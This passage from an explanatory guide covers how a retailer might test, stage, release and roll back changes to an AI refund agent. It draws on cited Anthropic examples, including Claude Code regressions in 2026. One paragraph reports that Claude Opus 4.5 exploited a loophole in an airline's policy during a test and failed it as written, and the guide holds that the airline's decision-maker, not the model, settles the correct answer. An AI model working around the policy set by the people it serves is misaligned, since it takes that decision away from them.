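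The ranges for six and two right answers out of ten overlap, but both versions were tested on the same cases, so a case-by-case comparison is fairer. Suppose four cases went from right to wrong and none went the other way. If the change made no real difference, each of the four would be equally likely to move in either direction, and the probability of all four moving the same way would be 2 × (½)⁴ = 12.5%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so even a fall from 60% to 20% is not statistically significant.

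The retailer shouldn't wait for statistical significance before acting on a bad result. A manager can read four cases in a few minutes, and if the agent keeps refusing customers she decided to refund, the change needs more work. Statistics matter more for showing that the agent now handles rare cases well. Natural cases accumulate too slowly for that, so the retailer will need constructed ones, preferably from several people who would think of different complications.

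### Who supplies the expected answers

A test measures agreement with the expected answer, which may be wrong. At BMO, the reviewers' annotations supply both the lessons and the answers to the held-out tests. If the reviewers all misread the same box on a tax form, the agent will learn the mistake and score better for repeating it than for reading the box correctly. Reviewers who saw the agent's answer before giving their own may add errors that favour the agent.

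The retailer can ask a manager who did not write the original notes to decide the rare held-out cases blind. Anthropic suggests a similar standard, that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether a result passes. If two managers disagree about a late return, the case should go to the owner of the returns policy before it becomes a test.

Anthropic also describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, had to solve a problem with a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. The airline might prefer to close the loophole, so someone with the authority to decide for the airline has to choose which answer counts as correct.

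### Retiring tests

Tests written for an old policy can block a correct update. If the retailer shortens its refund deadline from 30 days to 14, a stored test might still require a refund for an ordinary customer who asked on day 20. An agent that follows the new policy would fail this test, and a strict minimum pass rate could then stop the update from going live. ESCROW creates new cases when a policy changes, but Shu and colleagues describe no rule for removing old ones from the pool.

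Each test should name the policy version and precedent it depends on. When the policy's owner changes it, the software can list the affected tests, and the owner can give each one a new expected answer or retire it. The retailer should exclude retired tests from the score but store them with their dates.

A test is worth keeping even if the agent repeatedly fails it. *EVISKILL* (2026), a system for revising skill files, marks a piece of evidence as stale and stops using it if the edits it prompts keep failing their checks. That saves effort during learning, but a retailer that treated its tests this way would discard the rare cases its agent keeps getting wrong. A test that the agent always passes is also worth keeping, because a later failure would show that something has broken.

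### Releasing a change in stages

Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to check for. In spring 2026, three changes to Claude Code made it worse for some users, and Anthropic's internal tests did not initially catch the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), one bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality, and staff were using different versions from the public. Anthropic said it would run broader tests on every change to the system prompt, release changes gradually and allow time to watch for problems.

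The retailer could release a new version of its refund agent in three stages:

1. It runs the old and new versions on 100,000 past requests without acting on the results, and managers read the requests on which the two differ. If a rule about promises should affect one request in 10,000, about ten decisions should change. If 300 change, the rule is reaching too far. (Running the old version twice shows how many differences arise by chance.)
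2. It gives the new version 5% of live requests. If that version wrongly refunds 1% of them at $30 each, the mistakes cost $150 per 10,000 requests the retailer receives, instead of $3,000.
3. It increases the share if managers do not overrule the new version more often than the old one.

The second stage limits common errors well but is unlikely to reveal rare ones. The new version must handle 30,000 requests to be fairly sure of meeting a one-in-10,000 case, and if it handles only 5% of live requests, the retailer must receive 600,000 in total. The retailer could instead run both versions on every live request for a while and send disagreements to a manager. This doubles the cost of running the model, but it covers all the rare cases that arrive, except those that both versions get wrong.

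### Rolling back

If a release goes wrong, restoring the previous version is usually the quickest fix. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude Code to be less wordy. Combined with other changes, the instruction made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

To do the same, the retailer needs a saved copy of the instructions, skill files, precedents, code and model settings that worked together. It should also decide in advance when to go back to that copy, because people who have spent weeks on a change may be slow to abandon it.

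Releasing one change at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. Anthropic's three changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. If the retailer releases a new model and a new rule about promises in the same week and a problem follows, it may have to withdraw both to remove the one at fault.

The retailer cannot always fully reverse a change. A supplier may have retired the old model, in which case the retailer has to adapt its instructions to the new one. Restoring the old version also does not recover refunds already paid or put things right for customers the agent wrongly refused. If the log of the agent's decisions records which version made each one, the retailer can find those customers and should add their cases to the tests for the next release.
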